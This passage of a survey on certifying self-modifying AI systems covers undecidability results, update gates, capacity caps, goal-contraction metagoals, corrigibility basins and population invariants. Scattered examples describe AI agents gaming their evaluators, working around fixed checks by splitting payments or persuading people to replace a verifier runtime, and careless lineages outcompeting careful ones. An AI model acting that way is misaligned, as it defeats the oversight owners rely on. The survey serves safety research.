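In a slightly changed version of the example, version *n* runs *T* for *n* steps before each sum, gives a wrong answer if *T* has stopped, and then turns itself into version *n* + 1. The checker can always test the next version by running *T* for one more step. But the property survives forever only if *T* never stops, so deciding whether it does would require solving the halting problem. In the first section, *S* was the set of states from which a property holds now and at every later step. No algorithm can recognise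 the members of *S* in general, even when it can check every single modification.

### Gumbau's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a more general version. He represents self-modification as a computable operator Φ, which turns the code of any program into the code of its successor. He makes two further assumptions:

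- Programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically.
- At least one program with the property *P* has a successor without it, while a program that never answers lacks *P* both before and after the modification.

Let *Q* be the property that the modification does not change a program's status, which is whether it has *P*. By the first assumption, *Q* depends only on behavior. By the second, some programs have *Q* and others lack it. Rice's theorem therefore applies to *Q*, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status will change. Gumbau Mezquita calls this Rice's theorem "one level up" because it concerns the preservation of *P* instead of *P* itself.

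The first assumption is restrictive because it requires any two agents that act alike today to turn into agents that act alike, even if their memories or plans differ. The adding system violates it, since two copies can behave identically while carrying different successors. Real agents can do the same, so the direct construction describes them better.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that, under the same assumptions, no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even when the present one is known to be safe. His example contradicts this. In it, *P* is "answers every input", and Φ produces a successor that answers at most input 0. The successor never has *P*, so a checker that always predicts failure is always right. The undecidable question is whether the present version has *P*, which the developer is assumed to know already. The conclusion is true for some kinds of modification,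 as the adding system shows, but it does not follow from his theorem.

### Gates that accept only improvements

Developers of self-improving systems usually want each change to improve the system as well as do no harm. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, studied automated gates, such as test suites and reward models, that accept or reject each proposed update. They give every program *p* a true score *J*(*p*), which may be impossible to compute, and call *q* an improvement on *p* if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

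No gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other change. Let a program score 1 if it answers 1 to input 0, and 0 if it gives another answer or never finishes. The present program *p* answers 0. The proposed program *q* runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*) and answers 0 if the gate accepts *q*, or 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0, the same as *p*, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. The program *q* needs its own code to run the gate on this pair, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

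The same construction works for whether a property survives. The candidate breaks the property if the gate accepts it and keeps the property otherwise, which makes it an extreme case of a system that games its evaluator.

Moser and colleagues then consider an easier task. The searcher only has to find one improvement if the list of proposals contains any, and it may read the code that generates the list. Suppose the list consists of a program *q* followed by endless copies of *p*, and *q* outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 otherwise. If the searcher chooses *q*, it has chosen a program no better than *p*. If it chooses anything else, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement.

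Randomness does not help a gate that must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input. An ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority answer. That program would always be right, which the theorems rule out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to build a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. The theorems cover only algorithms, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a person, though that person's judgement may still be unreliable.

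Limits on time and on the number of proposals make checking possible again. Suppose the score counts only answers given within *T* steps, and the searcher considers at most *B* proposals, each of which must appear within a set time. The searcher can then run each candidate for *T* steps and return the first that scores higher than the present program. It accepts only improvements in this bounded score, and it finds one whenever the proposals within the limits include one. The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole search, which takes more than *T* steps.

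But these guarantees cover only the bounded score. Suppose that a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes longer than the limit on all of them. Its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another:

| Updates accepted | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
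| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks. This drift can happen without self-reference or any attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

### Checkers that may decline

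All these impossibility results concern a single method that must be right about every program. They still allow a method that approves only safe changes but also rejects some safe ones. According to the LessWrong post, the argument from Rice's theorem "proves too much", because it applies equally well to addition. No single method can recognise every program that adds correctly, but programmers write correct ones all the time because they choose designs they can understand.

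A self-modifying system can similarly use a gate that accepts only changes that come with a proof that the property survives. Checking a proof takes finitely many steps, and if the axioms are true, the gate never accepts a change that breaks the property. In the adding example, if *T* is a plain endless loop, the proof is easy and the gate accepts the strange successor. If *T* instead searches for a contradiction in the gate's own axioms, the successor is safe as long as those axioms are consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so the gate never receives a valid proof and rejects a safe change.

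Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind must miss infinitely many true improvements. A program could list every update the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list all the true improvements. They do not show how many of the missed improvements would matter in practice. The gate might accept almost every change an engineer would want, or almost none, as with the Gödel machine. Another option is to permit only certain kinds of change and prove once that each kind preserves the property.

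### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that building only systems that are certain to stop would avoid the limit. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its inputs are *L* bits long, a checker can run it on all 2^*L* of them and pass each output to a judge, a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. This settles the question in principle, but a text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each has about 10^2408 possible versions, which is too many to check.

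An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never stop, even though each call finishes. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Knowing that a program always stops is not enough to make its properties decidable. Both adding programs stop on every input, yet no algorithm can decide in general whether the second one is correct, because its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) discusses a large class of programs that always stop because each loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. Whether such a program ever outputs 0 is still undecidable.

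Some properties do become decidable for such programs. For example, a checker can find out whether the answer to input 0 is even by running the program. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out exactly which properties are decidable. If an algorithm can decide a property of behavior from the code of any program in such a class, an algorithm can also decide it from the program's answers and an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that gives those answers. For a method that has to work on the whole class, the code therefore adds little beyond that limit. Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check is possible because the programs are guaranteed to stop and their inputs are limited in size.

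Gumbau Mezquita replies that the check covers only one finite system at a time, but a system that rewrites itself may turn into any of infinitely many others. He cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. He adds that even one finite system may be too complicated to check in practice.

This reply works if the system can keep acquiring memory without limit. If all its future versions must fit in *M* bits, there are at most 2^*M* possible states. A checker with enough time could trace every move between them, including every self-modification, and find out whether the system can ever reach a bad state. But one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, and Melo and colleagues suggest designing for closer to 2^80.

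Current language models are closer to the finite case. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a model with a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and limited numerical precision, because such a model cannot carry out every possible computation. The practical obstacle is that verifying a neural network exactly is NP-hard, and all known methods for NP-hard problems can take exponential time. An agent that stores files and rents more computers is closer to the unlimited case.

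### Does lasting certification require a system to stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from his theorem that a system can stay certified as safe only once its behavior has stopped changing, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem itself. He regards open-ended self-modification as part of general intelligence, so he infers that only narrow AI can stay certified.

A small example that meets all his assumptions shows that this is wrong. Let *P* be "the answer to input 0 is an even number". At each modification, the successor's answer to any input is the present version's answer to that input plus its answer to input 1. If a program never answers, neither do its successors, so *P* never holds. A program that answers 2 to input 0 and 1 to input 1 loses *P* at the first modification, because its successor answers 3 to input 0. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem therefore applies, and no algorithm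 can decide for every program whether its status will change.

If we now start with the program that answers 2 to everything, its successors answer 4, then 8, then 16, and so on. The behavior never stops changing, but the answer to input 0 is always even, because if the answers to inputs 0 and 1 are both even, adding them gives even numbers again. "Both answers are even" is therefore an exact invariant that implies *P*, just as "*x* and *y* are both at least zero" implied "*x* is at least zero" in the first section.

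Undecidability is a property of infinite collections of questions, and any single question in the collection may be easy. So although no algorithm is right about every program, one may still be able to certify a particular series of programs.

Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that works with systems much more capable than a program that only doubles its answers. A judge examines each output before it leaves the system, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. However much the model behind the filter changes, every output that leaves the system will be one the judge approves, as long as the system cannot alter or bypass the judge. It is hard to write a judge that detects harm, especially when the harm comes from many outputs that each look innocent.

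Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the changes a system may make to itself can mean his theorem no longer applies, though such limits also reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. His theorem supports only the conclusion that no method can recognise every safe modification if systems may modify themselves in any way.

He also argues that adding supervisors does not help. If a second AI system supervises the first, and a third supervises the second, the last one has no supervisor. In his view, a supervisor that can judge everything a general system might do must itself be general and self-modifying, so his theorem applies to it too. A weaker supervisor monitors only part of the system's behavior, and some modification will cause damage in the part it does not monitor.

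A tower of supervisors cannot solve the general problem, because any finite number of programs working together amounts to one larger program, and Rice's theorem applies to that program too. But the claim that the top supervisor can never be certified depends on the assumption that it rewrites itself, and developers could leave its code fixed.

The argument about weaker supervisors applies to those that only run tests. If a supervisor tests version *t* on the inputs from 0 to *t*, each version can pass all its tests and still fail on the next input. In Agarwal's example of this problem, a system answers 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests that use no input between 0.04 and 0.06 cannot distinguish an aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 from a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06. A supervisor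 that reads the code can avoid this problem by looking up the threshold.

A supervisor that checks proofs can also be much simpler than the system it supervises, because finding a proof is usually far harder than checking one. Milawa, a theorem prover that replaces its own checker, has a core of only 2,000 lines, which vets the much more powerful checkers that Milawa later installs. People still have to trust that core and its axioms, but they only need to examine it once, because it stays the same when Milawa installs a new checker.

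## Which limits on self-modification make a guarantee possible?

No method can recognise every safe change if a system may rewrite itself in any way. Designers can make guarantees possible by restricting the changes, though this leaves the system less free to improve. They can specify in advance every form the code may take, keep one part fixed and use it to check the rest, cap how flexible the system's learning may become, or limit how much each change may alter the system.

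### Code whose possible versions are known

Because Shao and colleagues treat machine code as data, a single proof can cover every version of the code that a program may write. Suppose a program adds to a counter using an instruction that it overwrites after each use, alternating between "add 2" and "add 4". Proving that the counter stays even takes two checks. The first shows that if the counter is even and the instruction is "add 2", then after one pass the counter is still even and the instruction is "add 4". The second shows that if the counter is even and the instruction is "add 4", then after one pass the counter is still even and the instruction is "add 2". Together they cover every pass. A proof can also cover infinitely many versions. If the program may write "add *n*" for any *n*, then "the counter and *n* are both even" is an invariant, as long as the code that chooses *n* only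 produces even numbers.

A proof about one block of code is worthless if another block might overwrite that code. Shao and colleagues handled this with separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic in which each statement concerns only a certain region of memory. If a block provably touches only its own region, statements about other regions remain true after it runs, so programmers can verify each self-modifying part separately.

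The method needs a description of the possible versions that is narrow enough to imply a useful property. For a neural network, "any setting of these billion weights" is easy to write down but too broad, because it includes networks that behave terribly. "Any setting that makes the network honest" would be narrow enough, but nobody knows how to express honesty as a condition on the weights.

### A fixed part that checks the rest

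Even if nobody can describe a system's later versions in advance, a fixed component can still check what each version produces. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A fixed program, the trusted runtime, checks the proofs, keeps the scores and manages the test problems. The agents can rewrite everything else, including their prompts, their tools and the code that decides how to modify them. The initial agent made one attempt at each proof and could not repair a failed one. Over 15 generations, higher-scoring agents were more likely to become the parents of new versions.

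The runtime ignores anything an agent reports about its own success. It combines the theorem it originally set with the proof the agent returned and checks the result itself. It rejects proofs that contain top-level commands, which could swap in an easier theorem, or Lean's placeholders for missing steps. The agents' code runs in separate processes on a copy of the files, and the runtime reverts or rejects any change to its own files. The test problems get harder as the agents improve, but the runtime retires a problem only when every agent in that generation has solved it. An agent can therefore influence its own tests only through which theorems it proves.

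As long as Lean and the runtime have no exploitable bugs, "every problem recorded as solved has a valid proof" is an exact invariant, however much the agents' methods change. There is no such guarantee for the agents' ability. On 244 problems not used in the evolution, the initial agent solved 12.7%, one from generation 2 solved 38.9%, one from generation 9 solved 11.9%, and the best, from generation 15, solved 45.1%. All the solutions credited to the generation 9 agent were correct, even though it solved slightly fewer problems than the initial agent.

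Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that fixed parts will restrain AI systems at or above human level. He expects such a system to adjust its adaptable parts until they work around the fixed ones. It might also ask, bribe or bargain with people or other AI systems to change the parts it cannot change itself. He calls this a "strong feeling" and supports it with informal arguments.

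The force of the objection depends on what the fixed part checks. A cleverer Lean agent still cannot prove a false theorem. But if a fixed rule blocks any payment above $100, an agent can still spend $4,950 by making 50 payments of $99. The invariant "no payment exceeds $100" holds exactly, and the owner loses the money anyway. Nobody has a criterion for harm in general that is as exact as Lean's criterion for a proof, which leaves a lot of room for workarounds. Goertzel's point about bribery and bargaining applies even to Lean, because somebody can always replace the runtime, and an agent could try to persuade that person.

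A fixed part also preserves its designers' mistakes. Goertzel notes that human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them at any one moment may be incoherent.

### A cap on capacity

A designer can also limit how flexible a learner may become. In machine learning, a learner typically sees examples with correct answers and picks a rule for predicting the answers to new ones. The rules it can choose from form its hypothesis class. A larger class lets the learner fit the examples more closely, but if the class can fit any set of examples, the learner will also fit coincidences that don't hold for new ones.

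The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can fit under every possible assignment of yes and no answers. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates it with rules that answer yes when a polynomial is positive. For polynomials of degree 9, the VC dimension is 10. The learner can then match any answers to ten examples, even answers chosen by coin tosses, so a perfect match is no evidence that it will answer the eleventh correctly. An agent that may raise the degree whenever this improves its score can increase its VC dimension without limit, through steps that each look beneficial at the time.

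Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility-learning tension. A change can raise an agent's utility on the evidence it has while undermining the conditions it needs to learn from evidence at all. They divide self-modification into five kinds, which they call axes:

| Axis | Example of a change | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | a new learning rate | alters how the agent searches its class of rules |
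| Representational | new features or a retrieval memory | enlarges the class |
| Architectural | more layers or a new way of routing tasks to tools | matters through the class that results |
| Substrate | a computer with less memory | may make a learnable problem unlearnable |
| Metacognitive | a new procedure for approving changes | determines which other changes happen |

Their main theorem concerns the reachable set, which contains every rule in every class that the agent could adopt under its own procedure for accepting changes. The agent keeps a distribution-free guarantee of learning exactly when the reachable set has finite VC dimension. Such a guarantee means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to get that close to the best available rule, whatever process generates them. The proof applies classical learning theory to the reachable set.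 If its VC dimension is finite, every rule's observed error is close to its true error given enough examples, while if it is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every process.

The cap has to cover the classes of all the agent's versions together, not just each class separately. Suppose each version has only one rule, so its class has a VC dimension of zero. If the agent can choose among unlimited versions after seeing the examples, it can always find one that fits.

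To enforce such a cap, Wang and colleagues propose two tests for each change. Let *E*(old) and *E*(new) be the error rates of the current and proposed rules on a set of validation examples, which the agent does not train on. The validation test requires that

*E*(new) ≤ *E*(old) − (2*ε* + *τ*),

where *τ* is the smallest true improvement worth accepting and *ε* allows for luck in the choice of examples. The capacity test requires that the whole new class lie inside a set of rules that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. With *n* validation examples and a probability *δ* that the guarantee fails, *ε* is, up to a constant factor,

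√( (*K* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n* ).

The validation test subtracts 2*ε* because the new rule's true error may be up to *ε* higher than its measured error, and the old rule's may be up to *ε* lower. So if the measured improvement is at least 2*ε* + *τ*, the true improvement is at least *τ*.

Suppose *K* is 50, *n* is 10,000, *δ* is 5% and the constant is 1. Then ln(1/*δ*) is about 3, and *ε* is √(53/10,000), or about 0.07. If *τ* is 0.01, a change passes only if it reduces the measured error by about 16 percentage points. An agent with an error rate of 30% would have to reach about 14% in a single change, and no later change could pass, because the error rate would have to fall below zero. With a million validation examples, each change has to reduce the error by only about 2.5 percentage points, so up to 12 changes could pass.

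In return for this strictness, the 5% chance of failure covers all the changes together. The bound on *ε* holds for every rule in the fixed set at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation examples any number of times. But the designers must choose the set, the cap and the thresholds before anyone looks at the validation examples.

The guarantee also depends on the tests surviving self-modification. An agent that benefits from a larger class would also benefit from loosening the capacity test. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the tests either stay fixed or change only in ways that keep the same cap. They admit that this creates a regress, because whatever enforces this requirement must also be protected from change, and do not claim to have solved it.

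A low VC dimension does not always make learning possible. Suppose an agent must learn a threshold among the whole numbers, such as "answer yes from 5,000 upwards". The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of only 1. But if the agent moves to a computer whose memory has 1,000 possible states, it can represent at most 1,000 different rules, so it cannot approximate every threshold.

Algorithmic changes leave the class alone, but they can still cause overfitting. Wang and colleagues consider a common type of learner that adjusts its parameters in small steps to reduce its error. They bound the expected gap between its error on *m* training examples and its error on new ones by

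(2*LG*/*m*) × *M* × *e*^(*βM*),

where *M* is the sum of all the step sizes, and *L*, *G* and *β* describe how sharply the error responds to the parameters. If these three constants are 1 and *m* is 10,000, the gap is at most about 0.0005 when *M* is 1 and about 0.15 when *M* is 5. When *M* is 10, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The result also assumes that the training examples do not affect the choice of step sizes, which excludes a system that revises its learning method in response to what it learns.

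### Why learning is not the same as safety

In these theorems, "error" can mean any measure the designers choose, so the theorems apply equally to a system that learns to detect fraud and to one that learns to commit it. A program with a single harmful behavior also passes the capacity test, because a class with one rule has a VC dimension of zero.

Such a program could not take in a correction either, so a cap on capacity does not even ensure teachability. In their later paper on teachability, Wang and colleagues add a lower limit on the ability to learn and suggest reserving some learning capacity for future corrections. An agent with too much capacity, however, can treat a correction as an isolated exception. If told not to delete one customer's files, for example, it might keep deleting everyone else's. Even a teachable agent may behave badly before anyone corrects it, so Wang and colleagues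 require a safe system to behave acceptably now and remain correctable later.

The theorems also assume that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. They therefore don't cover a trading agent whose own trades move prices, an agent that chooses what to read, or a system whose users change their requests in response to it. They also don't cover opponents who study the agent to find inputs it handles badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cap on reachable capacity may still help in these cases, but the proofs would need different statistical tools.

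An agent that crosses the boundary loses the guarantee but may still be able to learn. Large neural networks often do well on new examples even when their capacity is too high for these bounds to guarantee anything. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they argue that an agent free to keep enlarging its class cannot rely on it in general. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it does not show how often real agents cross the boundary or what happens when they do.

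### Accepting changes to prompts and tools

Most self-modifying agents in use today change the harness around their language model, meaning its prompts, code and tools, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask when it is safe to adopt such a change. An agent usually rewrites its harness in response to tasks it has failed, and the rewrite may make it worse at tasks it used to handle well.

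Suppose that each task earns a score between 0 and 1. Let *Z* be the share of tasks the agent currently fails. Let *L* be *Z* times the average improvement on those tasks, and let *D* be the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks it currently handles successfully. The change in the agent's average score is then at least

*L* − (1 − *Z*) × *D*.

In the worst case, every change on the successful tasks is a loss. For example, if the agent fails 30% of its tasks and a new harness raises its score on them by 0.5 on average, *L* is 0.15. If scores on the other 70% change by 0.1 on average, the loss there is at most 0.07, so the overall gain is at least 0.08.

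In practice, the agent's developers have to estimate these numbers from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues propose a rule that accepts a change only if the guaranteed gain remains positive after allowing for error in every estimate. Suppose the estimates equal the numbers in the example. If each may be off by up to 0.02, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.08 to about 0.04. If each may be off by up to 0.05, the gain becomes negative and the rule rejects the change.

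The guaranteed gains add up over many changes, even if later changes depend on earlier ones, but so do the chances of error. To be 95% sure of the total gain after 100 changes, developers could allow each change a 0.05% chance of a misleading estimate. For an unlimited series, these chances would have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small, as in Bukatin's requirement. Developers also need fresh reference data after each change they adopt.

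The rule protects an average, which may hide the loss of a property that matters. If *D* can be as high as 0.05, a group that makes up 5% of the successful tasks can go from perfect scores to total failure. Tasks that require refusing dangerous requests might be such a group. Cai and colleagues analyse a stricter condition that protects every group above a chosen size. For groups of 5%, this condition may require about 20 times as many test tasks.

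The score may also differ from what people want. If the difference is at most 0.02 for every possible output, the true gain is at least the measured gain minus 0.04, however many changes the agent has made. The 0.02 limit is a strong assumption for an agent that keeps selecting changes for their scores, because this selection favors outputs whose scores are too high.

As an agent improves, it eventually reaches a score above which no change can pass the rule. For an agent that fails 10% of its tasks, with a limit of 0.1 on *D* and a combined allowance for error of 0.02, this ceiling is 1 − 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.89. An agent that already scores 0.9 may still be able to improve, but the possible gain is too small to outweigh the losses that the rule allows for. A second rule counts only the losses measured for each candidate, so some improvements above the ceiling can pass it. However, any reliable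 rule faces worst cases in which halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the expected number of test runs.

Cai and colleagues showed that a cautious test can reject useful changes, using DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems. Three procedures for rewriting a harness produced 288 outputs. On separate tasks, with three runs of each, about a third of the outputs appeared to meet the target for improvement without excessive change elsewhere. Only two passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks in each of four settings. Further runs on one rejected candidate supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 percentage points on the tasks used for this check. In the original validation, its estimated gain on failed tasks had been well above the required minimum, but the guaranteed gain, after allowing for error, was below it.

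A rule that rejects most good changes may still be worth having if the changes it accepts are reliable. But it cannot ensure that the agent keeps improving. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first change leaves the agent unable to produce another change that the rule would accept.

### Changes that shrink

If every modification can move a system's goals by 0.01 on some scale, they may be 10 away from the original after 1,000 modifications. Suppose instead that each modification first shrinks the existing deviation to 90% of its size and then adds up to 0.01:

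new deviation ≤ 0.9 × old deviation + 0.01.

A system that starts with no deviation can then reach deviations of 0.01, 0.019, 0.0271 and so on, but the deviation never exceeds 0.1, because at 0.1 the shrinkage removes 0.01, as much as the new error can add. "The deviation is at most 0.1" is therefore an approximate invariant that survives any number of modifications.

The contraction theorem, which Stefan Banach proved in 1922, also relies on shrinkage. A contraction is a rule that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below 1. In a suitable space, the theorem guarantees that a contraction leaves exactly one point unmoved, and that applying the rule repeatedly from any starting point converges to that point.

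Goertzel uses this theorem to propose metagoals, which are goals about how a system should manage its own goals. A system with his basic metagoal spends part of its effort on making each change to its goals smaller than the last:

*d*(next goals, present goals) < *c* × *d*(present goals, previous goals),

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of goals and *c* is below 1. If *c* is 0.9 and the first change is 0.1, all the changes together add up to less than 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. The goals therefore settle down, although they may end up ten times as far away as the first change took them.

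Goertzel wants the metagoal to influence a system that can rewrite anything, including the metagoal, so he does not rely on it staying fixed. In one version, the metagoal also requires that changes to itself shrink. In another, the system can revise its measure of distance too, as long as those revisions shrink.

He argues that, because goals largely direct the rest of the system, the metagoal would make the system's whole development contract on average. In a noisy world, the goals would keep fluctuating slightly. He describes his proofs as rough sketches, and the step from the metagoal to contraction has a gap. Suppose two systems start with goals 5 apart, and both sets of goals then shift in the same direction by 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. Both systems satisfy the metagoal with any *c* above one half, but their goals remain 5 apart, whereas a contraction would bring them closer together.

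If the whole system did contract, then by the theorem every starting point would lead to the same end state, so a system with good goals and one with terrible goals would become alike in the long run. The theorem doesn't ensure that this end state is good, so a guarantee of safety also requires that deviations shrink towards a state people have reason to want.

Goertzel lists other ways the argument could fail. Noise from the environment may be stronger than the metagoal, or a rare event may move the goals a long way in one step. The measure of distance may not capture the differences that matter. Self-modifications outside the metagoal's scope may gradually weaken its influence.

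He proposes a looser alternative, moderated goal evolution, for systems whose goals should develop. The metagoal steers the pace of goal change towards a target rate, so the goals can keep changing indefinitely. This gives people time to react, but it doesn't limit how far the goals can eventually move.

### How wide is the basin?

A system that contracts only near good behavior may still be safe, because small deviations correct themselves. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system moves towards that state. Suppose that each modification turns a deviation *x* into 2*x*². A deviation of 0.4 becomes 0.32, then about 0.20, then 0.08, and keeps shrinking towards zero. A deviation of 0.6 becomes 0.72, then 1.04, then 2.15, and keeps growing. The basin ends at 0.5, and a single large shock can push the system past that point.

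The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility, a disposition to accept and assist correction, has a broad basin of attraction. An AI system that mostly wants to help its overseers would want them to find and fix its faults, including faults in its corrigibility. It would also try to build successors that its overseers could correct. If he is right, developers need only make a system roughly corrigible, and self-modification will make it more so.

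The argument holds only if the system notices the fault and treats it as a fault. A system with a slightly wrong idea of what counts as helping may pass that idea on faithfully to its successor. The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues studied do this, so an error in their goals does not shrink. The learner with a fading correction channel fails differently, because each modification weakens the correction that should pull it back. It may therefore leave the basin without ever opposing its overseers.

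Bukatin conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain when change is gradual, and he suggests ways to phase modifications in. A system can run a new component slowly at first, or install it in only a few copies of itself. A neural network can give new connections very small weights, or scale down the new component's output, and increase these values as confidence grows. The new version then has no overwhelming advantage over the old one, and people can more easily work out what has changed.

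Slow modification alone does not make the deviation shrink. In the calculation above, halving the error added at each modification from 0.01 to 0.005 also halves the limit on the deviation, from 0.1 to 0.05. If nothing shrinks the deviation, halving the error only doubles the time it takes to reach any given size. A component may also behave well at a tenth of its full strength and badly at full strength. Bukatin's suggestion to keep some copies from older generations running unchanged helps more directly, because developers can compare a new version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. They can then correct deviations too small to notice at any single step.

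There is little evidence that real systems contract in the way these arguments need. Bukatin describes an experiment led by Eric Zelikman in which a program that calls a language model repeatedly improved its own code. With GPT-4, each improvement was smaller than the last, and performance levelled off after a few rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the program got worse. The shrinking improvements resemble contraction, but they concern performance, and a system can stop improving without returning to its original goals. Tallam's agent, which did not fully recover when he restored its instructions, is weak evidence against a strong pull back to the starting point. Researchers could test for contraction more directly by giving many copies of a system slightly different dispositions and letting each copy modify itself repeatedly. They could then measure whether the copies became more alike, and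 whether they moved towards the disposition their designers intended.

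## What can be conserved in a population of agents that rewrite themselves?

The guarantees described so far apply to one system and its successors. But developers run many copies of their AI systems, and copies that modify themselves separately become separate lineages, which may compete for computers, money and users. A property can then become rare even if no lineage loses it, because lineages that lack it may multiply faster.

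Suppose that 99% of the agents in a population check each modification carefully before adopting it. The other 1% skip the checks, and the time they save lets them multiply 5% faster per generation. The ratio of careless to careful agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. After 100 generations it is 1.05^100 / 99, or about 1.33, so careless agents make up about 57% of the population. After 200 generations they make up more than 99%, even though no lineage has changed its habits.

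"Every agent is careful" survives better than "most agents are careful". If all the agents start out careful, all their successors stay careful and no careless agent joins from outside, the population remains careful forever. But a single careless agent breaks this property, and a large population has many chances to produce one. Suppose each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of making a lineage careless. A single lineage then has about a 0.01% chance of becoming careless over 100 modifications, but among 10,000 lineages, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With the same 5% advantage, the descendants of one careless agent among 10,000 would make up half the population after about 190 generations, unless its line died out early.

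Careful agents could prevent this by acting against careless ones. If they shut down 5% of the careless agents in each generation, the ratio of careless to careful agents is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it slowly falls. If they shut down only 4%, the factor is 1.008 and the careless agents still take over eventually. The property that has to survive therefore includes how agents treat other lineages, as well as how they design their own successors.

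Totals cause a similar problem. Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that successors can each stay within a limit they inherited while the population as a whole exceeds it. Keeping a total fixed requires a quantity that is conserved across the whole population.

### Place invariants in Petri nets

A Petri net is a simple model of many things changing at once. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. Suppose one place holds a token for each free computer, another holds a token for each running agent, and every agent needs two computers. Starting an agent removes two tokens from the first place and adds one to the second, and stopping it does the reverse. With 10 computers, the counts of free computers and running agents might go from (10, 0) to (8, 1) to (6, 2). The number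 of free computers plus twice the number of agents is always 10.

A place invariant is a weighted count of tokens that stays the same whichever transition occurs. This one guarantees that there are never more than five agents, no matter what order they start and stop in. In an ordinary net, each transition moves fixed numbers of tokens, so the weights can be found by solving a set of linear equations, one per transition.

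Engineers also redesign nets, and *Invariant-Preserving Transformations for the Verification of Place Transition Systems* (Cheung and Zeng, 1998) gives conditions for telling whether a change preserves the place invariants. It covers five kinds of change, such as inserting, removing or replacing part of a net, but in each case somebody changes the net from outside. *Self-Modifying Nets, a Natural Extension of Petri Nets* (Valk, 1978) describes nets that change their own rules as they run. In these nets, the number of tokens that a transition moves can depend on how many tokens some place currently holds, and other transitions can change how many it holds.

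For example, let *A* be the number of vouchers a group of agents holds, *B* the hours of computing time in its account, and *C* the hours each voucher is worth. One transition redeems a voucher, which removes one token from *A* and adds *C* tokens to *B*. Another raises *C* by 1 and removes one token from *B* for every voucher the group still holds, so it can occur only if *B* is at least *A*.

| Step | Vouchers *A* | Hours *B* | Rate *C* | *C* × *A* + *B* |
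|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Cash a voucher | 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Raise the rate | 3 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Cash a voucher | 2 | 8 | 3 | 14 |

The group's total claim on computing time, *C* × *A* + *B*, never changes. Cashing a voucher replaces a claim to *C* hours with *C* actual hours. Raising the rate makes each voucher worth one hour more, but the charge for raising it equals the total increase across all vouchers.

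A voucher would have to count for as much as *C* hours, but *C* changes, so the only fixed weights that work are all zero. The conserved quantity is nonlinear because it multiplies two of the counts together. Solving linear equations will therefore not find it, but once somebody has guessed the formula, you can verify it with a line of algebra for each transition.
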